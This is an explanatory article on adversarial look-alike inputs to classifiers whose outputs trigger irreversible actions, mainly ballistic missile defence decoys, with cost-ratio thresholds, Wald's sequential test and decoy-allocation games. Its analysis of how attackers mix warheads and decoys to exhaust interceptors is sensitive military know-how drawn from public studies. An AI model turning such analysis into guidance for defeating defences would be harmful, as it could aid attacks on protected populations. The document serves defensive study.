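# Adversarial look-alike inputs to classifiers that trigger irreversible actions

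## What is a look-alike input, and why does it matter more when the action cannot be undone?

A look-alike input is an object or signal crafted to make an automated classifier put it in the wrong class. Such inputs matter most where the classifier's output directly triggers an action, as when a defence launches an interceptor, a drone strikes a vehicle, a car brakes hard or a filter cuts off a broadcast. An adversary can benefit by making a harmless thing look dangerous, which draws the action to the wrong place, or by making a dangerous thing look harmless so that it escapes the action. Missile defence is still the clearest example. US advisory boards had identified decoys as a way through missile defences by 1957, according to *Countermeasures, Penetration Aids, and Missile Defense*, a history from the Washington think tank CSIS.

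### One warhead among ten decoys

In *Discrimination Performance Requirements for Ballistic Missile Defense*, a study for the US research centre Lincoln Laboratory, Weiner and Rocklin (1994) analyse an attack of one warhead and ten decoys against a defence with only a few interceptors. They assume that each interceptor destroys whatever it is fired at, so the defence can fail only by misidentifying objects. With eleven interceptors, the defence could shoot at everything and would not need to tell the warhead from the decoys. With one interceptor and no ability to tell them apart, it would hit the warhead one time in eleven.

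The classifier separates warheads from decoys. A warhead usually differs from a decoy in mass, but radar and infrared sensors cannot weigh an object in space. They measure other properties, such as how the object moves, and a computer combines these measurements into a score that estimates either the object's mass or the likelihood that it is a warhead. A higher score means the object is more like a warhead. The defence sets a threshold and fires at every object that scores above it.

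The threat is the object the system is built to act against, here the warhead. A positive is any object that the classifier treats as a threat, rightly or wrongly, and a decoy is a harmless object that the attacker built to be classified as positive. If the decoy succeeds, the defence has a false positive, or false alarm, and wastes an interceptor. If the warhead scores below the threshold, the defence has a false negative, which missile engineers call leakage, and does not fire at it. Weiner and Rocklin regard leakage as the more serious error because its consequences are immediate, whereas false alarms do harm by depleting the supply of interceptors. Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other.

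Both errors occur because the scores of warheads and decoys overlap. An object's motion is only loosely linked to its mass, so even a flawless sensor would produce a spread of estimates for each kind of object, and measurement error widens that spread. Weiner and Rocklin measure how far apart the scores are with the k factor, or separation, which is the distance between the average scores of warheads and decoys divided by their common standard deviation. At a separation of zero, the classifier does no better than chance. Better sensors can remove only the overlap caused by measurement error. The rest comes from the objects themselves, which the attacker designs.

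Some look-alike inputs arise without any intent to deceive. A missile in flight sheds its spent booster stage, fuel tanks and other hardware, which travel along with the warhead. In a 2010 study quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the US government, pointed out that the defence must pick the warhead out of this debris even when the enemy has deployed no decoys.

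### Simulation, antisimulation and masking

Weiner and Rocklin name three ways for an attacker to increase the overlap between the scores of threats and decoys. In simulation, the attacker makes decoys resemble threats, which raises the decoys' scores. In antisimulation, the attacker makes threats resemble decoys, which lowers the threats' scores; a warhead altered this way is a disguised threat. In masking, the attacker varies or obscures the appearance of both warheads and decoys until their scores are little help in telling them apart.

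Decoys are easier to use in space. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a study of how well the United States could stop a North Korean attack, explains that light and heavy objects follow the same path in a near-vacuum, so a flimsy decoy keeps pace with a warhead until both meet the atmosphere. Simulation still requires a decoy that looks reasonably like the warhead. Antisimulation doesn't, because the attacker can alter or enclose the warhead to make it look like one of many cheap objects. The defence then can't rely on knowing what a warhead looks like, since the enemy can change its appearance and may do so without warning. The study group thinks that look-alike decoys might need flight tests, which other countries can watch, while an attacker might test some forms of antisimulation well enough indoors.

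Look-alikes also take up space that the attacker could use for warheads. Heavier decoys can match a warhead more closely, but fewer of them fit in the space of the warhead they replace. In one of Weiner and Rocklin's examples, the attacker can carry ten warheads, or replace any of them with ten decoys each, against a defence whose classifier has a separation of 3. If the defence has ten or twelve interceptors, the most damaging attack includes decoys. If it has eight, the most damaging attack is ten warheads and no decoys, because the warheads already outnumber the interceptors.

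Experts disagree about how hard it is to build a good decoy. JASON held that an attacker with reasonable time, money and expertise could in principle field countermeasures that the defence could not match at any reasonable marginal cost, but added that much was still unknown about whether they would be feasible in practice. CSIS is more sceptical, arguing in its history that talk of simple balloons and metal wire overlooks how hard it is to procure even simple military hardware. It cites Britain's Chevaline programme as a slow and expensive attempt. Flight tests of the main US system have not settled the question, because none of the 18 intercept tests through 2018 included realistic decoys, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Decoys Used in Missile Defense Intercept Tests* (2019).

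### Look-alikes and perturbations

Most recent research on fooling classifiers starts instead from adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an input, chosen to alter the classifier's output while the true class stays the same. For example, according to the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, a few pieces of tape on a stop sign can make a self-driving car read it as a green light. The sign is still a stop sign, and any human driver would stop.

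A physical decoy is a separate object, whereas a perturbed input is a slightly altered version of an original. A perturbation exploits the way a particular classifier reads its data, so a better classifier could still get the answer right from the same data. But if a decoy balloon and a real warhead return the same signals to every sensor the defence has, the data contain no difference for any classifier to find, and the defender needs other measurements.

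In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) ranked real attackers by how much freedom they have over the input. The most restricted attacker receives a random input and may change it only in ways that no human could detect. With more freedom, the attacker may change it visibly as long as the content survives, as when someone crops and reframes a pirated boxing match to get it past a copyright filter. An attacker with still more freedom makes an input from scratch, which need only look unsuspicious or carry a working payload, as malware must. The least restricted attacker may use any input at all. Gilmer and colleagues counted well over fifty papers on defences that assumed a random starting input and a small permitted change, but they could not find one convincing real-world case in which an attacker needed the change to be undetectable.

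Under this scheme, a disguised warhead is in the same category as malware, because it can look like anything as long as it still explodes. A decoy is even less constrained, because it has no payload to protect and only has to fit on the missile and survive the flight.

Gilmer and colleagues responded to the doctored stop sign example by noting that an attacker could knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) at RAND, a US research organisation, reached a similar view of military systems in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*. They found that many attacks meant to hide objects from a classifier are infeasible in the field because they require too much knowledge of the target system, and noted that older methods of concealment can be cheaper.

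The two kinds of attack overlap somewhat. Researchers first studied perturbations as changes to the pixels of a digital image, but an attacker can also print a pattern and place it in the scene. Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, studied such printed patches against software that finds objects in pictures taken from above. A vehicle hidden by a patch is a disguised threat, just like one under a camouflage net. The term look-alike input covers both, as well as decoys.

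### What irreversibility changes

Many classifiers can afford to be wrong for a while. Achenchabe, Bondu and colleagues (2021), in *Early and Revocable Time Series Classification*, put the difference in formal terms. They consider a system that receives measurements one after another and must choose when to commit to an answer. If the answer is irrevocable, the total cost is

C_m(ŷ | y) + C_d(t),

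where the first term is the cost of answering ŷ when the truth is y, and the second is the cost of having waited until time t. If the system may revise its answer, only the last answer counts towards the first term and the time of that answer towards the second, but each change of mind adds a fee.

One of their examples is a car travelling at 120 km/h. Its camera picks up a dark shape 300 metres ahead, with a 0.008 probability of being an obstacle, and the car begins to brake. Once the shape is within the radar's 100-metre range, the radar finds nothing there, the system recognises a dark spot on the road, and the car releases the brake. The first answer was wrong, but later evidence corrected it, and the car lost some speed. Their opposite example is the Normandy landing of June 1944, which Eisenhower could postpone but could not call back.

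Achenchabe and colleagues then measured how much a classifier gains from being able to revise its answers. On 34 standard data sets, only 3 per cent of first answers were worth revoking when the penalty for waiting was low, and 8 per cent when it was moderate. Even so, the methods that could revise did significantly better than the one that could not over a wide range of penalties. They lost the advantage when the penalty for changing an answer was more than about a tenth of the penalty for a wrong one. A launched interceptor is far past that point because it cannot be recalled. The data sets also contained no adversary. A decoy is designed to make the early evidence misleading, so being able to revise is probably more valuable against decoys than it was in these experiments, though Achenchabe and colleagues did not test this.

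Each time the missile defence mistakes a decoy for a warhead, it uses up an interceptor that it may need for the real one. Suppose that the eleven objects arrive one at a time in random order, and that the classifier always recognises the warhead but has a one in ten chance of mistaking each decoy for one. In about 38 per cent of attacks, a defence with one interceptor will already have fired it at a decoy when the warhead arrives, so the warhead gets through even though the classifier recognises it. A second interceptor cuts that to about 10 per cent. Interceptors are scarce in practice too. The American Physical Society counts 44 in the system that defends the continental United States against intercontinental missiles.

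A defence can reduce errors by observing objects for longer before it fires, but only until its last chance to intercept. Weiner and Rocklin show that, in an attack of two warheads and four decoys against two interceptors, fewer warheads get through if the defence can measure all six objects before committing an interceptor than if it must decide on each object as it arrives. The time available is limited, however. A North Korean warhead would spend some 20 to 30 minutes in space on its way to the United States and less than a minute in the atmosphere at the end. If the defence is still undecided when its last chance to intercept passes, it has in effect treated the warhead as harmless, whatever its classifier might have concluded with another minute of data. Holding fire is therefore not a safe default, because it avoids wasting an interceptor on a decoy at the risk of letting a warhead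 through, and neither error can be undone.

### Where the problem arises

In missile and air defence, the classifier decides which objects detected by radar or infrared sensors to intercept, and a mistake can waste an interceptor, let a weapon through or bring down a friendly aircraft. In drone targeting, software looks for vehicles or people in aerial images, and a strike on the wrong target kills people. Driver assistance mistakes are only sometimes reversible, since a car can release its brakes after a sudden stop, but the stop may already have caused a collision behind it. SecurityWeek reports that the US standards institute NIST has used confusing lane markings as an example of an attack on such vehicles. In automated blocking, a filter removes messages, programs or video streams that it classifies as harmful. A user can recover an email from the spam folder, but if a copyright filter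 wrongly cuts off a live match, viewers miss it.

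## How sure must the system be before it acts?

Firing and holding fire are both risky, so a defence needs a rule for how much evidence justifies a shot. The standard rule from statistical decision theory depends on the sensor, but just as much on how much harm each kind of error does and on how many harmless objects accompany the threats, which the attacker chooses.

### The cost-ratio rule

Suppose a computer has turned a sensor's measurements of an object into a score x. Write p for the probability, before any measurement, that an object is a threat. Write f_T(x) for the relative frequency with which threats produce the score x, and f_D(x) for the same frequency among harmless objects. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability that this object is a threat:

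P(threat | x) = p f_T(x) / [p f_T(x) + (1 − p) f_D(x)].

Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative, and let correct decisions cost nothing. The expected cost of acting is C_FP times the probability that the object is harmless. The expected cost of holding back is C_FN times the probability that it is a threat. The system should act when holding back would cost more. Putting the Bayes formula into that comparison and cancelling the shared denominator leaves

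f_T(x) / f_D(x) > [C_FP × (1 − p)] / [C_FN × p].

The left side is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often a threat would produce this score than a harmless object would. Everything on the right side is set before the sensor measures the object.

Equivalently, the system should act when the probability of a threat exceeds C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN), where C_FP is the harm from a false alarm and C_FN is the harm from a missed threat. If both errors are equally harmful, the probability must exceed 50 per cent. If a missed threat is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, a probability just over 1 per cent is enough.

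The car that Achenchabe and colleagues describe began to brake when the chance of an obstacle was 0.008. By this rule, braking was right only if hitting an obstacle is at least 124 times as bad as braking for nothing. That ratio is easy to accept for light braking that the car can release a moment later, but harder for an emergency stop in dense traffic. Irreversibility affects the formula by making a false positive worse.

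The same reasoning applies wherever someone must turn a score into a yes or a no. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) lists the military, health care and manufacturing among the fields that face such problems. An appendix from the US National Academies plots the share of sick people that a medical test catches against the share of healthy people that it wrongly flags. The slope of that curve is the likelihood ratio, and the best cut-off is where the slope equals a ratio that depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Even with a better algorithm, someone must still choose the cut-off. CREATE (2022), a research centre at the University of Southern California, points out that in airline passenger screening the scores of dangerous and harmless people will overlap however accurate the algorithm is.

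According to the American Physical Society, the main US missile defence system would fire four or five interceptors, costing about $70 million each, at every object it could not rule out as a warhead. Mistaking one decoy for a warhead would therefore cost roughly $280 million to $350 million, while a single warhead over a major city could kill a million people. On those figures, shooting at nearly everything looks like the right choice.

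The defence can't fire at every object, because it would run out of interceptors. At four or five per object, 44 interceptors are enough for between eight and eleven objects. The harm from a false positive is the chance that the defence will have nothing left for a warhead. That chance depends on the size and make-up of the attack, so it can't be worked out from the price of an interceptor. Instead of weighing the harm from each kind of error, Weiner and Rocklin look for the rule that lets the fewest warheads through while firing, on average, a set number of interceptors. The best rule is still to fire at every object whose likelihood ratio exceeds some constant, chosen so that the expected number of shots matches the supply.

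### Who sets the base rate?

The probability p is the base rate, the share of threats among all the objects that the classifier sees. In medicine the population supplies it, and no disease can recruit healthy patients to crowd the waiting room. In an attack with M warheads and N decoys, p is M / (M + N), so the term (1 − p) / p in the rule is simply N / M, the number of decoys per warhead. The rule becomes

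likelihood ratio > (C_FP / C_FN) × (N / M).

If an attacker sends ten times as many decoys, the defence should require ten times as much evidence before each shot. This holds even if the decoys are no better than before and the attacker knows nothing about how the classifier works. If the defence raises its threshold to match, it misses more warheads, and if it doesn't, it fires at ten times as many decoys.

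### Weiner and Rocklin's model

How much this hurts depends on how far the scores overlap. Weiner and Rocklin assume that the scores of threats and decoys both follow a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, with the same standard deviation. Measure scores in units of that standard deviation, and let the decoys' average be 0. The threats' average is then k, the separation. For a threshold t,

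leakage = Φ(t − k) and false-alarm rate = 1 − Φ(t),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

Plotting one error rate against the other for every possible t gives one curve for each value of k. At k = 0 the curve is a straight line, so a defence that limits leakage to 10 per cent must accept false alarms on 90 per cent of decoys. As k grows, the curve bends towards the corner where both error rates are zero. Moving the threshold changes the defence's position on its curve, but only increasing k gives it a better curve. In practice, k falls when a sensor has too many objects to measure properly and rises when the defence combines several sensors.

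To turn error rates into interceptors, count the objects that score above the threshold:

expected shots = M × (1 − leakage) + N × false-alarm rate.

The first term counts the warheads the classifier detects, and the second counts the decoys it mistakes for warheads. The physicist Dean Wilkening uses the same sum in *A Simple Model for Calculating Ballistic Missile Defense Effectiveness* (1999) and calls it the apparent number of warheads.

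Weiner and Rocklin's basic example has one warhead, ten decoys and leakage held at 10 per cent. This puts the threshold 1.28 standard deviations below the warheads' average, and k determines how many decoys are expected to be mistaken for warheads.

| Separation (k) | False-alarm rate | Expected shots | Share of positives that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4% | 1.3 | 68% |
| 2 | 24% | 3.3 | 28% |
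| 1 | 61% | 7.0 | 13% |

In every row, 0.9 of a shot goes to the warhead and the rest go to decoys. The number of shots rises faster as separation falls. A drop from 3 to 2 adds about two shots, and a drop from 2 to 1 adds nearly four. Weiner and Rocklin conclude that a defence can make up for poor discrimination by buying more interceptors, but that this becomes expensive when discrimination is very poor.

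If the attacker sends a hundred decoys instead of ten against the good classifier, with k = 3, the false-alarm rate is still about 4 per cent and leakage is still 10 per cent, so by the usual measures the classifier performs as well as before. But it now mistakes more than four decoys for threats on average, which raises the expected number of shots to 5.2. Only about 17 per cent of the objects it classifies as threats are real. If a drone used such a classifier to choose vehicles to strike, about five strikes in six would hit something harmless.

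That example keeps the threshold fixed. A defence that follows the cost-ratio rule would raise it as decoys are added, and would then let more warheads through. Suppose that letting a warhead through is a hundred times as bad as wasting a shot, and that k is 3. Against one warhead and ten decoys, the rule sets a low threshold, and 1.2 per cent of warheads leak through. With a hundred decoys, leakage under the best threshold is 6.7 per cent. With a thousand it is 23 per cent, and the defence still fires about twelve shots. The defence is then about twenty times as likely to miss the warhead as it was with ten decoys, even though it has the same sensor and makes the best possible decision each time.

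Since numbers matter this much, an attacker may prefer many poor decoys to a few good ones. *Computational methods for decoy discrimination and optimal targeting in ballistic missile defense*, a dissertation from the University of California, Los Angeles, formulates the choice as a formal problem of finding the balance of decoy quality and quantity that gets the most warheads through within a limit on weight or volume. In the model above, ten decoys with a separation of 2 draw 3.3 expected shots when leakage is 10 per cent. If the attacker could carry a hundred lighter decoys instead, they would draw more shots in total as long as their separation stayed below about 3.3, even if each one was easier to tell from a warhead than the original ten.

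Ten per cent leakage is also a generous allowance for a defence against nuclear weapons. Wilkening asks what it would take to have an 80 per cent chance of stopping all ten warheads in a group of ten. The system must detect, track and correctly classify each warhead with a probability of at least 0.978, because 0.978 to the tenth power is about 0.8. Even if detection and tracking were perfect, classifier leakage could not exceed 2.2 per cent. At k = 3, reducing leakage from 10 per cent to 2.2 per cent raises the false-alarm rate from 4 per cent to 16 per cent. With ten decoys for every warhead, the defence would need to engage about 26 objects to stop ten warheads.

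### The allocation game

So far the attacker's mix of warheads and decoys has been fixed. Weiner and Rocklin let the attacker choose it, in a game with three moves. The defence first builds its system, which fixes the number of interceptors, I, and the separation, k. The attacker then decides how many warheads to give up for decoys. If each warhead makes room for R decoys and the missiles could carry M₀ warheads in all, the attacker can pick any M and N for which

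M + N / R = M₀.

Finally, with the attack under way, the defence sets its threshold. The leakage that the defence must plan for is therefore

L(I, k) = max over M and N of [min over t of L(M, N, I, k, t)],

which is the damage from the worst possible mix, given that the defence responds to that mix as well as it can.

The order of moves reflects what each side can find out. Weiner and Rocklin assume that the attacker knows how many interceptors there are and may know k, but does not know the threshold. The defence knows the largest number of warheads the missiles could carry, and may know R and the total number of objects. Moving last helps the defence more than it may seem, because if it knows both M₀ and R, and the attacker has filled the missiles, it can work out the mix by counting the objects. With M₀ and R both equal to ten, for example, 28 objects must be eight warheads and twenty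 decoys. The defence still doesn't know which objects are warheads, but it knows the base rate. The attacker can prevent the defence from working out the base rate by using decoys of an unfamiliar weight.

Take again Weiner and Rocklin's payload of ten warheads, each replaceable by ten decoys, with k = 3. The defence sees every object before it fires and uses all its interceptors, none of which miss. Working the example through with the formula for expected shots gives approximately these results:

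| Interceptors | Most damaging attack | Warheads that get through, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 warheads, no decoys | 2.0 |
| 10 | 8 warheads, 20 decoys | 0.3 |
| 12 | 6 warheads, 40 decoys | 0.1 |

Against eight interceptors, trading one warhead for ten decoys would confuse the classifier a little but cut the average number of warheads that get through from 2.0 to about 1.3, so the attacker does better without decoys. Against ten or twelve interceptors, a warhead-only attack would fail completely because the defence could shoot at and hit every warhead, so the attacker needs decoys to get any through. Weiner and Rocklin find that as the number of interceptors grows, the best attack contains a larger share of decoys and fewer warheads get through.

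Decoys help the attacker most against defences of medium strength. In a version of the game with two layers of defence, Weiner and Rocklin find that once the first layer has more than about 1.6 interceptors for every warhead the missiles could carry, the best attack again contains no decoys. By then the defence can tell warheads from decoys well enough, and has enough interceptors to cover its mistakes, so replacing warheads with decoys weakens the attack.

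An attack without decoys may thus mean only that the defence is too small to be worth deceiving. The present US system could be nearly that small. The American Physical Society considers a salvo of ten North Korean missiles. At four interceptors per object, ten warheads without decoys would use up 40 of the 44 US interceptors. If each missile also carried ten decoys, a classifier with a separation of 3 and leakage of 10 per cent would require about 53 interceptors.

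### How far to trust the numbers

Wilkening's model drops Weiner and Rocklin's simplest assumption, that interceptors never miss. If each shot has a 70 per cent chance of destroying a warhead, and the shots fail independently, four shots destroy it 99 per cent of the time. But the defence must also fire four shots at every decoy it mistakes for a warhead, so false alarms use up interceptors four times as fast. If each warhead came with two decoys that the classifier could not tell from the real thing, 100 interceptors would stop only about as many warheads as 33 would without decoys.

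Extra shots don't help when the classifier mistakes a warhead for a decoy, because the defence never fires at it. Wilkening groups this error with failures of tracking and communication, which affect every shot at once. If the classifier mistakes 10 per cent of warheads for decoys, the defence will miss at least one warhead in ten, however many interceptors it owns. Assuming perfect interceptors is therefore fairly harmless when estimating how good the classifier must be, but it is misleading when deciding how many interceptors to buy.

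The Gaussian assumption is more doubtful. In *Parametric Classification Techniques for Theater Ballistic Missile Defense*, an article from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, Silberman warns that k gives correct error rates only if both sets of scores are Gaussian with equal variances, and that "this is rare." An attacker could deliberately make these conditions less likely to hold. If decoy scores vary twice as much as warhead scores but keep their average, the threshold that gave 4 per cent false alarms at k = 3 gives about 20 per cent. A high score also no longer reliably indicates a threat, because the most extreme scores now come mainly from decoys.

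Weiner and Rocklin offer a partial answer. The defence can reduce each object's measurements to a likelihood ratio and still apply a single threshold, however many measurements the sensors take and however many kinds of decoy the attacker mixes together. But the simple error rates derived from bell curves no longer apply, and the defence must know how often warheads and decoys produce each measurement.

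Silberman's own example shows that the error rate can depend heavily on the shape of the score distributions. The defence must pick out the one warhead known to be present, so it chooses the most warhead-like object instead of using a threshold. He tests this method on six simulated warheads and ten simulated harmless objects. As the number of harmless objects grows, the chance of picking the wrong one levels off at 50 per cent, because three of the six warheads score higher than any harmless object in the sample. If the scores were Gaussian with k = 3, the defence would pick wrongly about 10 per cent of the time against ten decoys, 32 per cent against a hundred, and almost always if there were enough decoys. Silberman grants that a larger sample would probably contain a more convincing decoy, but sees no formal way to allow for objects that the simulation has not produced.

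The assumption that an attacker can most easily break is that the defence knows the separation, k. Suppose the defence expects a separation of 3 and sets its threshold for 10 per cent leakage, but the true separation is 2. If the attacker has closed the gap by making better decoys, leakage stays at 10 per cent while false alarms rise from 4 per cent to 24 per cent. The defence might notice this, because it would see far more apparent warheads than it planned for. If the attacker has instead made the warheads look more like decoys, the false-alarm rate does not change, but leakage rises to 39 per cent. Against one warhead and ten decoys, the expected number of shots falls slightly, from 1.3 to 1.0, so the operators would get no warning of the extra leakage from the count of positives.

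This is less of a problem in ordinary radar detection, partly because noise does not adapt to suit an enemy. A radar searching for a faint signal examines millions of small regions of space, so it needs a false-alarm rate of perhaps one in a hundred million. Weiner and Rocklin say engineers often achieve this because they understand the statistics of noise so well. They see no hope of such rates against decoys, because the link between what an object is and what a sensor measures is neither well enough understood nor repeatable enough.

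To learn what an enemy's warheads and decoys look like, the defence must watch that enemy's missile tests. Wilkening notes that US intelligence failed to monitor North Korea's 1998 Taepo Dong launch accurately, and that newer missile powers may test less often than the United States and Russia did. A defence with little information may have to set its threshold very low to be confident of catching warheads, which increases false alarms. The American Physical Society also expects that the United States would be unlikely to know the decoys in detail beforehand. Simulation could fill some of the gap, but the fiscal year 2025 report from DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, still listed the need for an adequate, accredited set of simulations.

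## What happens when time or sensor capacity runs out?

So far we have assumed that each object gets a single score, but a radar or camera usually measures an object many times. Each measurement, or look, adds evidence and takes time. Looking for longer can reduce both false positives and false negatives, which moving the threshold can't do. But the last chance to act may come before the evidence is good enough, or there may be more objects than the sensor can measure.

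### Wald's sequential test

The standard rule for when to stop looking comes from the statistician Abraham Wald. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, introduced the sequential probability ratio test, which early users applied to quality control in factories. The user first chooses a tolerable false-positive rate, α, and a tolerable false-negative rate, β. After each look, a computer takes the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio for that reading and adds it to a running total, which starts at zero. Readings typical of threats push the total up, and readings typical of harmless objects push it down. The test ends when the total reaches one of two bounds:

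total ≥ ln[(1 − β) / α]: classify the object as a threat

total ≤ ln[β / (1 − α)]: classify the object as harmless.

While the total is between the bounds, the sensor takes another look.

If both error rates are 1 per cent, the bounds are +4.6 and −4.6. If the readings also follow the bell curves of the previous section, with a separation (k factor) of 1 per look, a reading of x adds x − 0.5 to the total. Readings of 1.4, 0.2 and 2.1 would bring the total to 0.9, then 0.6, then 2.2, which is still between the bounds, so the test would continue. On average, a threat raises the total by 0.5 per look and a decoy lowers it by the same amount, so each needs about nine looks to reach its bound. A test that fixes the number of looks in advance needs 22 for the same error rates, because it takes as many looks in obvious cases as in hard ones.

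The average evidence per look is k²/2, so an attacker who halves the separation makes the test four times as long. At a separation of 0.5, the sequential test needs about 36 looks and the fixed-length test 87. (The sequential figures ignore the small amount by which the last look overshoots the bound, so the true averages are slightly higher.)

Adding decoys also slows the decision. If the attacker sends a hundred times as many, the defence must cut α from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent to keep the number of false alarms the same. That raises the upper bound to 9.2, so identifying a threat takes about 18 looks instead of nine.

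Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with equal or lower error rates needs fewer looks on average than the sequential probability ratio test, whether or not the object is a threat. But the proof applies only to two fully specified alternatives. *A Modification of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, by Anderson, points out this restriction and proposes a change to shorten the test. The restriction matters because an attacker can build something that fits neither description. If an object's readings average exactly halfway between those of a threat and those of a typical decoy, the total doesn't tend toward either bound. At a separation of 1, it takes about 21 looks on average to reach one. Such a decoy uses up sensor time even if the test eventually classifies it correctly.

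### A deadline of nine looks

Suppose the defence must decide after nine looks. If it wants equal error rates, it does best to use all nine and classify the object by whether the total is above or below zero. Nine independent looks triple the separation because the noise in their average falls by a factor of three, the square root of nine.

| Separation per look | Average looks for 1% errors, sequential test | Looks for 1% errors, fixed-length test | Error rate after nine looks |
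|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 22 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 36 | 87 | 23% |

At a separation of 1, nine looks are enough on average, but the deadline still raises the error rate from 1 per cent to 7 per cent because the number of looks needed varies widely. With the bounds set for 1 per cent errors, a little under half of all threats are still undecided after nine looks, and at a separation of 0.5 the figure rises to about 99 per cent.

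A designer who keeps those strict bounds must therefore choose what the system does by default with undecided objects. If it holds fire, it lets through nearly half the threats at a separation of 1 and almost all of them at 0.5. If it fires, it shoots at the same shares of decoys. Under a short deadline, this default determines most of the outcomes, even though the strict bounds make the system look careful. Any time set aside for a human check shortens the deadline further.

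### Errors that more looks can't remove

These figures assume that every look brings fresh, independent noise. But a decoy that happens to resemble a warhead will resemble it at every look, so extra looks run into the same limit as better sensors. If d is the distance between the class averages, s_o the real spread within each class and s_m the noise in one look, then

separation after n looks = d / √(s_o² + s_m²/n).

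More looks shrink only the second term under the root. Suppose a single look gives a separation of 1, and real differences among objects account for a tenth of the variance. After nine looks the error rate is 13 per cent, instead of the 7 per cent it would be if all the variance shrank with more looks. Even with unlimited looks it falls only to 5.7 per cent, so waiting longer cannot achieve the 1 per cent that the designer asked for.

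Wald's test does not detect this. If its formula treats all the variance as noise that is independent in each measurement, the total for a warhead-like decoy still climbs to the upper bound. In this example, the test would be wrong about 8 per cent of the time, although its bounds implied an error rate of 1 per cent.

Sensor errors can persist from look to look in the same way. A miscalibrated radar is wrong in the same direction each time, and a slowly tumbling object may show the same face for several looks in a row. If every pair of looks has a correlation of 0.1, nine looks are equivalent to only five independent ones, and no number of looks is equivalent to more than ten. Taking looks faster doesn't help much, because looks close together tend to share errors. Waiting for the object to turn, or measuring it from another angle, may help more.

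### An adversary who adapts

An attacker might also change an object's behaviour while the defence is watching. *Sequential Adversarial Hypothesis Testing* (Modak, Bakshi and colleagues, 2025) analyses an adversary who sees every past reading. The paper models each of two classes as a set of probability distributions. Before each reading, the adversary picks a distribution from the set for the object's true class, and the reading is drawn from it. The defender knows both sets but not the adversary's choices.

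Modak and colleagues assume that the two sets have no distribution in common, that each set contains every mixture of two of its distributions, and that no single reading can rule out either class. They measure the distance from a distribution p to a distribution q by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(p‖q). This is the average log likelihood ratio per look when the readings come from p, so for the bell curves above it is k²/2.

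The closest pair of distributions, one from each set, determines how fast the error rates can fall. The adversary can simply use that pair at every look, and then no test can gather evidence faster than the distance between them allows. The defender can calculate its likelihood ratios as though the adversary were doing exactly this. If the adversary switches to some other distribution in the set, a geometric inequality guarantees that the average look adds at least as much evidence for the truth. Watching the past readings therefore gains the adversary nothing in the long run. (The distance from p to q can differ from the distance from q to p, so there may be two closest pairs, and the test keeps a running total for each.)

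In a fixed-length test, both error rates fall exponentially as the number of looks grows, but making one fall faster makes the other fall more slowly. Modak and colleagues show that a sequential test can make both fall as fast as a fixed-length test can make either one fall alone. The sequential test keeps this advantage under a soft deadline, which it must meet with high probability but may occasionally overrun, whereas an interceptor's last chance to fire is a hard deadline.

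The results are also asymptotic, meaning they describe what happens as the number of looks grows without limit. In the bell-curve example, the limiting theory predicts that a sequential test will need a quarter as many looks as a fixed-length test with equal error rates. At error rates of 1 per cent, the sequential test actually needs nine looks and the fixed-length test 22, a reduction of a little under 60 per cent. Modak and colleagues leave finer approximations to future work, so their theorems don't give the error rate for a defence limited to nine looks.

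The assumption that the sets don't overlap matters more for decoys. If an attacker can make a decoy's readings follow the same distribution as some possible warhead's, the distance between the sets is zero, and looking for longer doesn't help tell the two apart. Decoy designers aim for this case, which Modak and colleagues exclude because it makes the mathematical problem trivial.

### Attacks that aim at delay

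If a defence has a deadline, an attacker may succeed just by delaying its answer. Pan, Li and Tan (2022), in *Asymptotic Nash Equilibrium for the M-ary Sequential Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Game*, model this as a game in which the defender tries to finish quickly while keeping its error rates below a set limit. The attacker distorts the readings, within a limit the defender knows, to make the test last longer. They find a pair of strategies that, in the limit as the permitted error goes to zero, neither side can improve on by changing its own strategy alone. The defender can do better if the attacker doesn't know which class the object belongs to, but whoever builds a decoy does know.

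*A Panda?* (2020) describes a similar attack on early-exit neural networks. These networks can give an answer at several points and stop at the first one where their confidence is high enough, so easy images take less computation than hard ones. The attack makes small changes to images that prevent early exits. In experiments on four such networks and two standard sets of small images, it removed 90 to 100 per cent of the benefit of exiting early and made processing 1.5 to 5 times slower in a typical setup of small connected devices. Some changes worked on many different images, and the attack could succeed with limited knowledge of the network.

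These were ordinary photographs, and no weapon or vehicle depended on the classification. A designer can also remove the danger by allowing enough time for the whole network to run on every input, but this gives up the speed that early exits were meant to provide. A system that meets its deadline only because most inputs are easy lacks this protection. So does Wald's test, which saves time on average but has no fixed time limit.

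### A sensor that can measure three objects of eleven

A sensor also has to divide its time among objects. Looking nine times at each of eleven objects takes 99 looks, and a precise sensor may not have time for them. Weiner and Rocklin use the term "traffic decoys" for light decoys that exploit this limit. A precise measurement would easily expose them, but there are so many that the sensor can measure each only roughly.

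In one example, a defence faces one warhead and ten decoys. Its precise sensor has a separation of 3 but can measure only three objects. If the defence uses this sensor alone, it has to choose the three at random. It fires first at measured objects that look like warheads. If it has interceptors left, it fires at unmeasured objects at random, and then at measured objects that look like decoys.

Alternatively, the defence can begin with a crude filter that can measure all eleven objects but has a separation of only 1. The filter classifies objects above an upper threshold as warheads and objects below a lower threshold as decoys, and passes the uncertain objects in between to the precise sensor. The defence sets the thresholds so that the expected number of uncertain objects is three. Many pairs of thresholds would do that, but only one minimises leakage. The precise sensor's reading then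 supplements the crude one.

Working this example through for a defence that fires two interceptors on average, none of which miss, gives approximately these results:

| Sensors | Chance that the warhead gets through |
|---|---|
| Precise sensor alone, three objects at random | 60% |
| Crude filter alone, all eleven objects | 51% |
| Crude filter, then precise sensor on three | 27% |
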